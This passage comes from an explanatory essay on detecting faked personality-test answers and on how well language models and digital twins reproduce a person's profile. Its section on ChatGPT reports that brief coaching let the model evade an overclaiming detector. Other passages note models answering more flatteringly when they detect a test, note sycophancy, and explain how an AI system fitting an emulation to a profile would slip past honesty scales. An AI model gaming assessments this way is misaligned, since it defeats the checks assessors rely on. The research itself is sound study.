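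In the second experiment, which was a better test, 252 people answered a personality questionnaire and two overclaiming questionnaires, once honestly and once as if applying to be an accounts clerk. One overclaiming questionnaire covered subjects relevant to the job and the other did not. When people posed as applicants, their overclaiming rose by 0.75 standard deviations on the relevant questionnaire and by 0.43 on the irrelevant one.

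Because everyone had also answered honestly, the researchers could measure how far each person inflated their personality scores. This inflation correlated at 0.39 with overclaiming on the relevant questionnaire and at 0.27 with overclaiming on the irrelevant one. Overclaiming in the honest condition was unrelated to the inflation (−0.02), so a baseline recorded when nothing was at stake can't be used to predict how much a person would fake when applying for a job.

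In a third experiment, with 259 people and a more realistic selection procedure, overclaiming during selection predicted deviant behaviour afterwards. Dunlop and colleagues conclude that the method works best when people badly want the outcome and the questions cover knowledge they think will help them get it.

A smaller experiment supports the method. In *Detecting Applicant Faking With a Context-Specific Overclaiming Questionnaire* (2024), 123 people took part in a mock application and then reported how much they had faked. Their overclaiming predicted these reports about as accurately as the change in their scores between an ordinary setting and the application did. This is useful because measuring overclaiming takes one session instead of the two needed to measure a change in scores.

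The method is harder to apply to someone recording a baseline for an emulation, because no job description lists the knowledge they might want to claim. Someone who hopes to be remembered as cultured might exaggerate their knowledge of novels but answer honestly about accounting. The assessor would have to guess which subjects mattered to that person.

### How often a flag is right

An assessor who flags a test taker as a probable faker needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. That depends on how accurate the detector is and on the base rate, the share of test takers who fake.

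Imagine a detector that catches 60% of fakers and wrongly flags 10% of honest people. An employer uses it on 1,000 applicants:

| | If 30% fake | If 10% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakers flagged | 180 of 300 | 60 of 100 |
| Honest people flagged | 70 of 700 | 90 of 900 |
| Total flagged | 250 | 150 |
| **Share of flags that are right** | **72%** | **40%** |

The detector is equally good in both columns. When fakers are rarer, it has fewer of them to catch and more honest people to flag by mistake, so most of its flags are false positives. The general formula is:

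share of flags that are right = (base rate × share of fakers caught) / (base rate × share of fakers caught + (1 − base rate) × share of honest people flagged)

Passing the test isn't conclusive either. If 30% of people fake, 120 of the 750 who pass are fakers, or 16%, so passing roughly halves the probability that someone faked.

The detector in this example is probably better than the ones assessors have. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, fakers must score about 1.5 standard deviations higher than honest people on average for a detector to catch 60% of them while flagging only 10% of the honest. In the accounts clerk experiment, overclaiming rose by only half that much. With that difference of 0.75 standard deviations, a cut-off that flags 10% of honest people catches about 30% of fakers. If 30% of people fake, 56% of those flagged are fakers, and if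 10% fake, 25% are. This calculation may slightly understate how well detectors work, because the experimental average includes people who exaggerated very little, and determined fakers may stand out more.

Among honest people, the conscientious and agreeable are the most likely to score over the cut-off on a social desirability scale and be mistaken for fakers. They are also the people an employer would most like to hire.

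The earlier working figure of a third can serve as the base rate of faking for an old job application. Nobody knows the rate among people recording a baseline for an emulation. If it is low, an assessor who discarded every flagged baseline would mostly discard honest ones.

### ChatGPT against human fakers

Robie and colleagues tested whether a language model could fake a personality questionnaire without attracting suspicion. They ran two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults recruited through the online platform Prolific with 100 runs of ChatGPT. According to Hogrefe, the people and the model received a job description and tried to make the best possible impression. Some were also coached, by being told that the assessment included ways of detecting faking. The researchers used two such methods, an impression management scale and an overclaiming questionnaire.

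ChatGPT raised some of the scores that mattered for the job, but without coaching it did not consistently do better than people. Coaching barely lowered impression management scores for either group, but it considerably reduced ChatGPT's score on the overclaiming questionnaire. Before coaching, ChatGPT overclaimed more than the human fakers, but afterwards there was no meaningful difference between them.

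The small effect of coaching on impression management is a little surprising, since coached people in the earlier experiment with integrity tests largely avoided claiming unlikely virtues. A general warning may be less useful than advice on which answers to avoid. The overclaiming result is easier to understand. A model trained on many texts about a subject may be able to identify invented terms but still claim familiarity with them when told to impress an employer. Telling it that someone is checking could reduce these false claims.

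As with the coaching video, the experiments compared the coached model only with other fakers, so it could still have looked more suspicious than an honest applicant. The experiments also used versions of ChatGPT from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger models have followed. The most worrying result is that a few words of coaching in the prompt removed the difference in overclaiming.

These methods are designed to detect exaggeration, so they are even less likely to catch an AI system that fits an emulation to a recorded profile. If the original person described themselves modestly, the system can reproduce the profile without claiming any unlikely virtues. If the baseline includes an honesty scale or an overclaiming questionnaire, the system can fit the emulation to those answers too.

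## Detecting faking from answer patterns and response times

Honesty scales need special items, and a well-prepared test taker can learn to recognise them. Assessors can also look for faking in the ordinary items, using either the pattern of answers or the time people took to give them. They can check the pattern even if an old file has no honesty scale, as long as it includes the individual answers.

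### What faking does to a set of answers

Fakers' answers cluster at the flattering end of the rating scale, and those whose honest scores are already high can't raise them much. Average scores therefore rise and the differences between people shrink, as *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* notes.

Faking also makes unrelated traits look related. In the earlier hiring example, three in ten applicants added one standard deviation to their conscientiousness scores. If the same people also did this for extraversion, and the two traits were unrelated, the recorded scores would correlate at 0.17 solely because the fakers had raised both.

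Neither trace can show that a particular person faked. An applicant with top scores on every trait may be faking or unusually well suited to the job, and the correlation can't be calculated from one answer sheet. To detect faking in individuals, psychologists need a model of how it changes each answer.

### A model with a faking dimension

Seitz, Spengler and Meiser (2025), in *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*, used the multidimensional nominal response model. It gives every possible answer to an item a number for how strongly it appeals to a particular person:

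appeal of answer k = a × t_k × trait + b × d_k × faking + c_k

The trait and faking scores belong to the person and are in standard deviations from the mean. The trait weight t_k rises in equal steps from the lowest answer to the highest, because people with more of a trait agree more strongly. The faking weight d_k is how desirable the answer looks. The slopes a and b measure how much the trait and faking affect this item, and c_k allows for some answers being more popular than others. The model then converts appeal into probability:

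P(answer k) = exp(appeal of answer k) / sum of exp(appeal) over all answers

To find the faking weights, the researchers asked 63 people to imagine applying for an apprenticeship at a bank and to rate how desirable each answer to each item would be. More agreement is not always better. Full agreement may look best for "I am well-organized", while a moderate answer may look best for "I am talkative". Here are simplified weights for these two items on a seven-point scale:

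| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait weight, both items | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Faking weight, "I am well-organized" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Faking weight, "I am talkative" | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose both slopes are 0.5 and an average person is equally likely to choose any answer. Someone one standard deviation above average in conscientiousness is then about 4.5 times as likely to choose the top answer to "I am well-organized" as the middle one. The same is true of someone of average conscientiousness who is one standard deviation above average in faking, so this item can't be used to tell them apart. For "I am talkative", someone one standard deviation above average in extraversion is also about 4.5 times as likely to choose the top answer as the middle one, but the faker is about 20 times as likely to choose the middle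 answer as the top one.

A computer fits the model to everyone's answers at once and then estimates each person's trait and faking scores. All the items share one faking dimension, which can account for correlations between traits that follow the desirability of the answers. The model also has dimensions for the habits of choosing extreme answers or the midpoint, whatever the item is about. A faking score of zero means that a person faked an average amount for that group, not that they answered honestly.

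### What the model did to real applicants' scores

Seitz and colleagues applied the model to 3,046 people who had taken a 48-item Big Five questionnaire when applying for bank apprenticeships in Germany. The table shows how some correlations between traits changed as the model became more complete.

| Pair of traits | Traits only | With answering habits | With faking as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability and agreeableness | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
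| Extraversion and openness | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Extraversion and agreeableness | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Average of all ten pairs | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

Much of the fall came from adjusting for people's answering habits, before faking was added to the model. The final average may also be too low, since correlations between the Big Five average 0.31 in a meta-analysis that the same research group uses as a benchmark. The questionnaires differ, so this is only a hint that the model may have removed some real overlap between traits along with the faking.

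To see how the model affected inflated averages, the researchers compared 546 applicants who were later hired with 365 apprentices who took the test when the results had no consequences for them. The hired applicants scored one standard deviation higher on faking. Adjusting for faking narrowed the gaps in trait scores, but the applicants still scored significantly higher on every trait except openness. Some of the remaining gap could reflect real personality differences, because the groups contained different people and the apprentices were older.

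Nobody knew which applicants had faked, so this study can't show whether the corrected scores were more accurate. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* (Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing this. In its experiment, 1,070 people answered 125 items both honestly and as applicants for a leadership job, in random order. The 10% who best matched the advertised personality earned double pay.

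People shifted their answers largely as the model assumes. When posing as applicants, they raised their answers by 0.74 scale points on items where full agreement looked best, but by only 0.31 where the midpoint looked best. Where full disagreement looked best, they lowered their answers by 0.58. In 22 of 25 comparisons, allowing for faking brought the trait scores people got as applicants closer to their honest scores. These improvements were small, but 19 of them were statistically significant.

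Scores from the two occasions also agreed better when the questionnaire included items on which the most desirable answer was in the middle or at the low end, and the model then added almost nothing. Most questionnaires lack this variety. On 87.5% of the items in the bank's questionnaire, desirability tended to rise with agreement, which makes faking hard to separate from the trait. If a questionnaire measured a single trait and desirability rose evenly with that trait on every item, the model could not separate faking from the trait at all.

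### Allowing for different strategies

The model assumes everyone's answers depend on both their traits and their faking score. But when researchers in an earlier study asked people to think aloud during a high-stakes questionnaire, some thought only about themselves, some only about the ideal applicant and some about both. *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (Seitz, Alagöz and Meiser, 2025) therefore presents a mixture model, which sorts people into groups that answer in different ways. For honest people, the faking slope b is zero. For pure fakers, who ignore their own personality, the trait slope a is zero. For people who edit their honest answers to make them more desirable, neither slope is zero.

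In simulations that included at least two of these groups, the model put between 96.9% and 98.5% of test takers in the correct group. The researchers knew each test taker's true group because they had generated the answers, using the same kind of model that then did the sorting. Real people may not follow any of the three strategies so neatly.

The researchers also applied the model to three sets of real applicants, including the bank applicants from the earlier study.

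| Applicants | Honest | Editing | Pure faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank apprenticeship (3,046) | 38.4% | 52.0% | 9.6% |
| Police traineeship (1,824) | 44.0% | 46.8% | 9.2% |
| Insurance agent (2,007) | 27.0% | 57.4% | 15.6% |

By this count, between 56% and 73% of applicants faked at least a little, far more than the third suggested by other methods. The model may be detecting small adjustments that a retest would miss, or it may be misclassifying some honest people as fakers. It assigned most individuals to a group with high probability, averaging above 93%, but those classifications could still be wrong.

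One check applied the model to 306 people who had answered the same items for career counselling, where faking would defeat the purpose. The model classed 80.7% of them as honest, 18.5% as editing and 0.8% as pure fakers. This is the expected pattern, but if everyone was honest, the model wrongly flagged nearly one in five.

The two analyses of the bank applicants also give different answers about whether more intelligent applicants fake more. In the model with one strategy for everyone, more intelligent applicants had somewhat higher faking scores (a correlation of 0.21). In the mixture model, they were more likely to be honest and less likely to be pure fakers. The models measure slightly different things, and the mixture model used only three of the five traits. There is no record of who really faked that could settle the question.

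### Does faking take longer?

Some studies have found that fakers answer more slowly than honest people, and others that they answer faster. Fakers may be slower if they think of the truth and then change it, or faster if they ignore the truth and pick the best-looking answer. According to a theory described in *Challenging response latencies in faking detection*, speed depends on whether an answer fits the image a faker wants to present, so people faking good give flattering answers faster than unflattering ones.

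People answering honestly are usually quicker to agree or disagree strongly than to give answers in between. Psychologists think this is because people consult a mental picture of themselves, and a statement that clearly fits or contradicts the picture is easy to answer. Two theories predicted that faking would flatten this pattern, one because fakers need time to exaggerate and the other because they don't consult a picture of themselves at all.

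Shoss and Strube tested the prediction with 60 students, in an experiment that Jarrett (2011) describes in *How not to spot personality test fakers*. The students completed a personality questionnaire honestly, then to make a good general impression, and then as ideal applicants for a job in either public relations or accounting. They showed the honest pattern all three times, and it was even more pronounced when they posed as public relations applicants. Shoss and Strube suggest that fakers also consult a mental picture, but of an ideal person instead of themselves. The public relations stereotype is almost a caricature, which makes many items very easy to answer.

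The students were faster overall when faking, although practice may explain some of the difference if the honest round came first. Shoss and Strube doubted that response times were a valid way to detect faking in general.

*Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (Seitz and Ulitzsch, 2026) may reconcile the conflicting results. Its mixture model uses both the answer and the response time to classify each answer separately, so a person can be honest about one item and fake the next. The model was applied to the 1,824 police applicants, who had seen each item on its own page. The median time was 5.86 seconds for answers classed as honest, 6.50 for edited ones and 4.74 for pure faking. Faking may therefore take longer than honest answering when people start from their honest answer and change it, but less time when they don't consider the honest answer at all.

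The evidence that edited answers are slow is weaker than the evidence that purely faked answers are fast. Seitz and Ulitzsch expected edited answers to take longest and built their model so that, on average, these answers had to take longer than honest ones. The data determined only how much longer. The model placed no such restriction on purely faked answers.

The times also overlap a great deal. Within each group, answers typically differed from the median by more than two seconds, about twice the gap between honest answers and pure faking. A simple cut-off would be of little use, because a quick answer might come from pure faking or an easy item, and a slow one from editing or careful thought.

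Even the full model was often wrong about individual answers. In simulated data, where the truth was known, it classified 63.3% of answers correctly, compared with 58.5% for a version without response times. If the share of honest answers in the simulated data was about the same as among the police applicants (48.6%), labeling every answer honest would have been correct nearly half the time. Seitz and Ulitzsch advise looking for general trends in a person's or an item's results instead of relying on single classifications.

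The model classed 614 of the 1,824 applicants as honest throughout and only 17 as pure fakers throughout. But it classed 25.5% of all answers as pure faking, while the earlier mixture model had put only 9.2% of the same applicants in that group. Estimates of how people fake evidently depend a good deal on whether the model allows for changes of strategy partway through.

### Training a computer on known fakers

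Researchers can use machine learning to try to detect faking without a theory of how it works. They give a program answers from people known to be honest or faking, and it looks for differences that it can use to classify new people. Röhner, Thoss and Schütz (2022) tried this in *Lying on the Dissection Table* on seven data sets with 1,039 people, nearly all students. They knew who was faking because they had told some participants to fake high scores, some to fake low scores and others to follow the normal instructions.

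The participants completed short questionnaires on extraversion, conscientiousness, self-esteem and enjoyment of thinking. They also took implicit association tests, which infer a trait from how quickly someone sorts words into categories. Röhner and colleagues measured success mainly with a score called F1, which combines precision (the share of people flagged who really are fakers) with recall (the share of fakers the program catches):

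F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect program scores 1. The groups of fakers and non-fakers were the same size, so guessing by coin toss would score about 0.5. The table shows the average scores for people who had not practised faking, with and without advice on how to fake.

| What the program had to detect | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Faking on questionnaires | 0.82 | 0.78 |
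| Faking on word-sorting tests | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Faking low scores, both kinds of test | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Faking high scores, both kinds of test | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Individual results ranged from 0.44 to 0.98, and both extremes came from the word-sorting tests. Advice on how to fake made fakers easier to catch on those tests, probably because they all followed the same few conspicuous instructions. It made little difference on questionnaires. Faked high scores were harder to detect than faked low ones, and job applicants mostly want high scores on desirable traits. Real applicants also seem to fake less than people who have been told to, so a program would probably do worse with them.

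The programs did only slightly better with individual answers than with total scores (0.83 against 0.81). An earlier study of a 134-item questionnaire had found a clearer advantage. *Lying on the Dissection Table* plausibly suggests that the difference arose because its own questionnaires, with only 10 to 16 items each, gave people less room to fake in different ways.

The items that best identified fakers varied with the direction of faking, practice and advice. On the conscientiousness questionnaire, the best item for detecting people faking low scores was "When I make a commitment, I can always be counted on to follow through". For people faking high scores, it was "I waste a lot of time before settling down to work". The rankings of items by usefulness were almost unrelated between the two groups (a correlation of −0.13). After three rounds of practice, the best items had changed for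 both groups. On the extraversion questionnaire, the ranking also changed when people received advice, especially if they were faking low scores.

Röhner and colleagues trained and tested each program on people who had faked under the same conditions. The programs' scores therefore don't show how well a program trained on one kind of faker would detect another kind. The shifting items suggest such a program would often do worse. An employer who trained a program on uncoached students could not assume it would catch coached applicants.

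### When the target is an honest person's answers

All these methods rely on faked answers differing from honest ones in a way that researchers can describe or learn in advance. The nominal response models measure a tendency to choose desirable answers, and the latest one also uses typical differences in response speed. The machine learning methods use whatever patterns distinguished earlier fakers from honest respondents.

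Copying an honest person's answers breaks this assumption, just as it evades honesty scales. A method that uses only the answers gives identical answer sheets the same result, so if it classifies the original as honest, it will also classify a perfect copy as honest.

A copy that matches only the trait scores might give an odd combination of individual answers, such as denying being tidy in general but claiming to be tidy in every particular. Statistics that measure how consistent a person's answers are might detect this. But, as with forced choice, the formulas for analysing answers can also generate them. For example, the nominal response model, with the faking slope set to zero, can turn the target scores into answers that look like an ordinary honest person's.

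Response times could still reveal that an emulation had been fitted to a profile, but only if someone had recorded the original person's times and kept them from whoever made the emulation. The emulation's speed would also depend partly on the computer running it. Machine learning might eventually find subtler differences, but it would need examples of emulations known to have been fitted to a profile and of others known not to have been, and no such examples exist yet.

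## Language models told to reproduce a personality profile

Nobody can fit a brain emulation to a recorded profile yet, but researchers can already tell a language model to answer a questionnaire as someone with a given personality would. They have also built digital twins, which are language models given data about one person so that they answer as that person would. Neither is an emulation, so a model that matches a person's profile is still not that person.

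This makes language models useful for testing how strongly a matching profile should count as evidence. If a model can reproduce a profile but behaves differently from someone who really has it, a match is poor evidence about behaviour. If a model can't reproduce the profile when told to, fitting answers to a profile is harder than the scoring arithmetic suggests, and a match should count as stronger evidence.

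### Trait levels on request

In *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), researchers from the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind gave personality tests to 18 language models. With suitable prompts, some models produced reliable and valid scores. The evidence for this was stronger for larger models and those trained to follow instructions.

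The researchers then changed the prompts to raise or lower chosen traits. A prompt might describe the model as organised, thorough and dependable to raise its conscientiousness score. According to the preprint *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), such prompts can make a model mimic particular kinds of human personality profile.

Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 that language models give more socially desirable answers once they can infer that they are taking a personality test. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that recent models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Many job applicants present a similarly flattering profile, so a model might come fairly close to an inflated baseline before being told anything about the applicant. It would be less likely to match an honest, unflattering baseline by accident.

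The review also notes that scores shaped in this way can predict how a model performs on a later task. However, Serapio-García warns in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable but "behave aggressively when carrying out real-world tasks".

### Whether behaviour follows

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether models behave in line with their questionnaire answers. Twelve models completed a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from psychological experiments. To measure risk-taking, the researchers had the models decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards brought rewards and bad ones penalties. They measured stereotyping with a word-pairing task, and honesty by comparing the models'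 confidence on factual questions with their accuracy.

Another task measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. Each model answered a moral dilemma with no correct answer, then saw it again with an opposing opinion from a user. Changing the answer to agree with the user counted as sycophancy.

Research on people suggests that certain traits go with certain behaviours. Agreeable people, for instance, tend to conform more. Among the models, only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour on the tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction expected from people, when chance would give 50%.

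Some larger models did better. The share of links in the expected direction, significant or not, was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model, compared with 43% to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only the largest Qwen model was clearly above chance, and with 12 models in the study, one such result could easily be luck.

Han and colleagues then told the models to adopt an agreeable persona and used logistic regression to test how well a model's scores predicted whether it had received this instruction. The coefficient was 3.95 for reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy. The odds that a model had received the persona were about 52 times as high when its agreeableness score was one standard deviation higher, but only 3% higher for the same increase in its sycophancy score, a difference that was not statistically significant.

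The result depended a little on the wording of the persona. Across three wordings, the coefficient for agreeableness stayed between about 3.6 and 4.4, while the one for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32. The value of 0.32 was significant but small, so the persona had a weak and inconsistent effect on behaviour.

A second persona, meant to increase self-regulation, raised questionnaire scores for conscientiousness even more than for self-regulation, and lowered scores for agreeableness and openness. Its effect on risk-taking was not significant. Anyone trying to reproduce a whole profile this way would have to correct unintended changes in other traits.

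### A fairer test of behaviour

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up by largely the same team, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that the Big Five predict specific behaviours poorly. Even in people, the correlation between a trait and a behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. At a correlation of 0.20, someone two standard deviations more agreeable than average would be only 0.4 standard deviations more sycophantic. A persona could therefore affect a model's behaviour as much as the corresponding trait affects a person's and still have little effect on a single task.

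They therefore also asked 11 models about the exact behaviour they would measure. A typical Big Five item is "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while one of the more specific items was about intending to flip cards carefully in this game. People's stated intentions of this kind correlate at about 0.47 with their later behaviour.

The table shows how the answers to these specific questions correlated with behaviour. The models did the task either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a separate one, where they could not see their earlier answers.

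| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the average correlation for the first three tasks was 0.40, similar to the figure for people. But models gave more stereotyped answers when they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. Only three of 88 correlations were significant, slightly fewer than expected by chance, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

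The link for sycophancy disappeared completely, which suggests that the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour. A model's answer about how it would respond to disagreement was still in the conversation and could affect how it then behaved. Once the conversations were separate, nine of the 11 models showed no reliable positive link overall. These included the large Qwen model that had done best in the earlier study. Its average correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

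The test may still have understated how well Big Five scores predict a model's behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues compared runs of the same model with different settings and standing instructions, but did not give it different personalities. The differences in trait scores between runs could therefore have been mostly noise, which would not predict behaviour even in a model with a perfectly consistent character.

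They also tried 30 different personas, which avoids much of this problem. The personas made the models' answers to the specific questions more consistent from one conversation to the next, but none of the nine models regained a reliable link between its answers and its behaviour.

Other researchers have found a similar gap. *ActTraitBench* (2026) gave 14 models personas with high or low levels of each trait. For 12 of the models, behaviour missed the target by more than the questionnaire answers did. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) lists several more studies with comparable results, but notes that each one measured the gap in a setting designed for that purpose. The gap may be larger or smaller when models do ordinary work.

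Human personality traits may not suit language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this explanation with a questionnaire about models' own habits, such as refusing too many requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models answered its 300 items 30 times each, and 151 people rated samples of the models' behaviour.

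The models' descriptions of themselves correlated at only 0.09 with the people's ratings. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40. People and a panel of language models that judged the same samples agreed reasonably well (0.51), so the behaviour was clear enough to rate.

On a trait called responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions agreed much better with the language-model judges (0.53) than with people (0.18). This is a reason for caution if an assessor plans to have one AI system judge the behaviour of an emulation built by another. The two systems might agree because they share habits rather than because of anything a person would notice.

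Some evidence does show that personas can affect behaviour. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, report that changing a model's traits also changes what it can do and how safely it behaves. But an assessor needs to know whether the behaviour changes in the same way, and by about the same amount, as it would in a person with those traits. The studies that compared models with people mostly found that it did not.

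An accurate emulation should act on its traits as much or as little as the original person did, so the gap in language models does not show that an emulation would have one. But the comparison is meant to test whether the emulation is accurate, so the assessor can't assume that it is. Even if all five trait scores matched, the assessor would not know whether the emulation gives in to pressure, takes risks or admits uncertainty as the original person would.

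### Twins made from interviews

A digital twin has to resemble one particular person, which is harder than playing an agreeable persona. The best-known attempt is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions, for about two hours each. The researchers then put each person's transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, into GPT-4o's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

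The people and their twins then answered the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour. They also completed a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and played five economic games, including the dictator game. Two weeks later the people did everything again, which showed how consistent they were. Park and colleagues used this to put the twins' results in proportion:

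normalized accuracy = twin's agreement with the person / person's agreement with themselves two weeks later

The twins gave the same survey answers as their originals 68.85% of the time, and the people repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalized accuracy of 0.85. For the Big Five and the games, the researchers used correlations instead of percentages, and the normalized figures were 0.80 and 0.66. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71 on the survey and 0.55 on the Big Five.

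These results concern recorded answers to fixed questions. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls them the strongest evidence so far that a model can match a particular person, but considers the match narrow. Nobody asked the participants' friends or relatives to talk to the twins and judge the resemblance.

The correlations also look better than they are, because the researchers calculated them separately for each person, across that person's five traits. Most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so a twin can get a high correlation without knowing anything about the individual. In this invented example, the twin gives everybody the average profile on a scale from 1 to 5:

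| Trait | Twin's score for everybody | One person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Extraversion | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Neuroticism | 2.7 | 2.6 |

The two columns correlate at 0.77, although the twin's scores are off by 0.60 points on average. A better test is whether people who score higher on a trait also have twins that score higher on it. For the GPT-4o twins, this correlation across people was 0.48 for the Big Five and only 0.09 for the games. An assessor comparing one emulation with one person can't calculate it, and should look at the size of the differences between the two profiles instead of how similar their shapes are.

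### The same people with a newer model

In a November 2026 revision of the paper, Park and colleagues corrected several errors, which they say did not materially change the results. They also repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5. Some of the new twins received the person's survey answers, with or without the interview. When these twins predicted a Big Five trait, the researchers removed all the person's answers about that trait, so the twins had to infer it from the rest of the prompt.

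The table shows the average distance between the twins' results and the people's, so lower figures mean a closer match. Big Five scores run from 1 to 5 and game choices from 0 to 1.

| Source of the prediction | Big Five error | Games error |
|---|---|---|
| Same average result for everybody | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Twin with demographic facts | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Twin with a short self-description | 0.63 | 0.27 |
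| Twin with the interview | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Twin with survey answers | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The person, two weeks later | 0.30 | 0.21 |

More information made the twins' personality scores noticeably more accurate. The best twins closed about half the gap between the demographic twins' accuracy and the people's own consistency. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the best twins' error was about six T-score points per trait, compared with about four for the people themselves. The emulation in the opening example was much closer, within two points on all five traits.

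In these experiments at least, a twin could become more like a person on the questionnaire without becoming more like them in the games. No twin predicted a person's choices in the games significantly better than any other, and none was clearly more accurate than predicting the average choice for everybody. One reason was that the twins tended to pick the highest-earning option more often than people do. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

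### Twins made from 500 answers

Toubia and colleagues published Twin-2K-500, a data set for making twins, with answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions, 279 of them from personality tests. Twins made from these data answered questions left out of their data with an accuracy of about 72%, which is 88% of the people's own consistency when they answered the same questions twice.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave these twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as privacy, politics and luxury goods, and compared their answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes. Most of the twins used GPT-4.1. The researchers measured accuracy by how close the two answers were:

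accuracy = 1 − average distance between the answers / range of the scale

Models without any information about the person already did nearly as well as the twins.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

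An accuracy of 0.748 on a seven-point scale means the twins' answers were off by about a point and a half on average. Twins given all the person's answers were not statistically significantly more accurate than twins given only 14 demographic facts. But the extra answers did improve the correlation, which means the twins were somewhat better at predicting who would score higher than whom.

The twins with full information had the person's complete answers to the personality tests in their prompts, but they still predicted the person's answers to new questions poorly. Some of this is expected, since a personality profile is little help in predicting whether someone would share a particular news article. But the twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own.

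The twins did particularly badly on questions where some answers were more socially desirable than others. Peng and colleagues saw signs that the twins gave more flattering answers than the people they represented. This tendency could make it harder for a language model to imitate someone who was unusually frank when recording a baseline.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) had better results in *Synthetic Personalities*, where they made twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey. Their best twins reached an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation across people of 0.59, about three times the correlation that Peng and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that the test questions came from the same survey as the answers in the prompts, so some of them probably covered related topics, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about new ones.

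Park and colleagues also found that twins could be more individual than those in the earlier study, at least on survey questions. Their best twins matched their originals' answers 73% of the time and a generic model's answers 64% of the time. Twins given only demographic facts matched their originals 61% of the time and the generic model 75% of the time.

Giving a model more data does not guarantee a better twin. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, used Twin-2K-500 to predict whether 30 people would buy each of 20 products. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, was right 57% of the time when given nearly all of a person's survey answers, only a little better than a coin toss. People asked twice gave the same answer 85% of the time. When the researchers replaced the full record with evidence from seven relevant questions and some rules for using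 it, accuracy rose to 62%. Larger models did not reliably beat the small one when both had the full record.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, similarly found that the relevance of the information mattered more than its quantity. Twins given only the information most closely related to the traits predicted Big Five answers nearly as well as twins given everything. But more than half of the items were tied to their traits significantly more or less strongly than in people, and often more strongly, as if the twins answered too consistently. Researchers can see this pattern only in a large group of twins, so an assessor with one emulation could not use it directly.

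### Giving the model the answer

Most of these twins had to infer a person's profile from other information. Someone fitting an emulation to a baseline would already have the profile, so the most relevant experiment is one in which the model is given it too.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) used data from 125 Facebook users who had shared their posts and Big Five scores. Four models, GPT-4 and smaller versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral, read a user's posts and then answered a 60-item questionnaire as that user. The posts did not consistently help, and in several cases models did as well or better by giving their default answers without seeing the posts.

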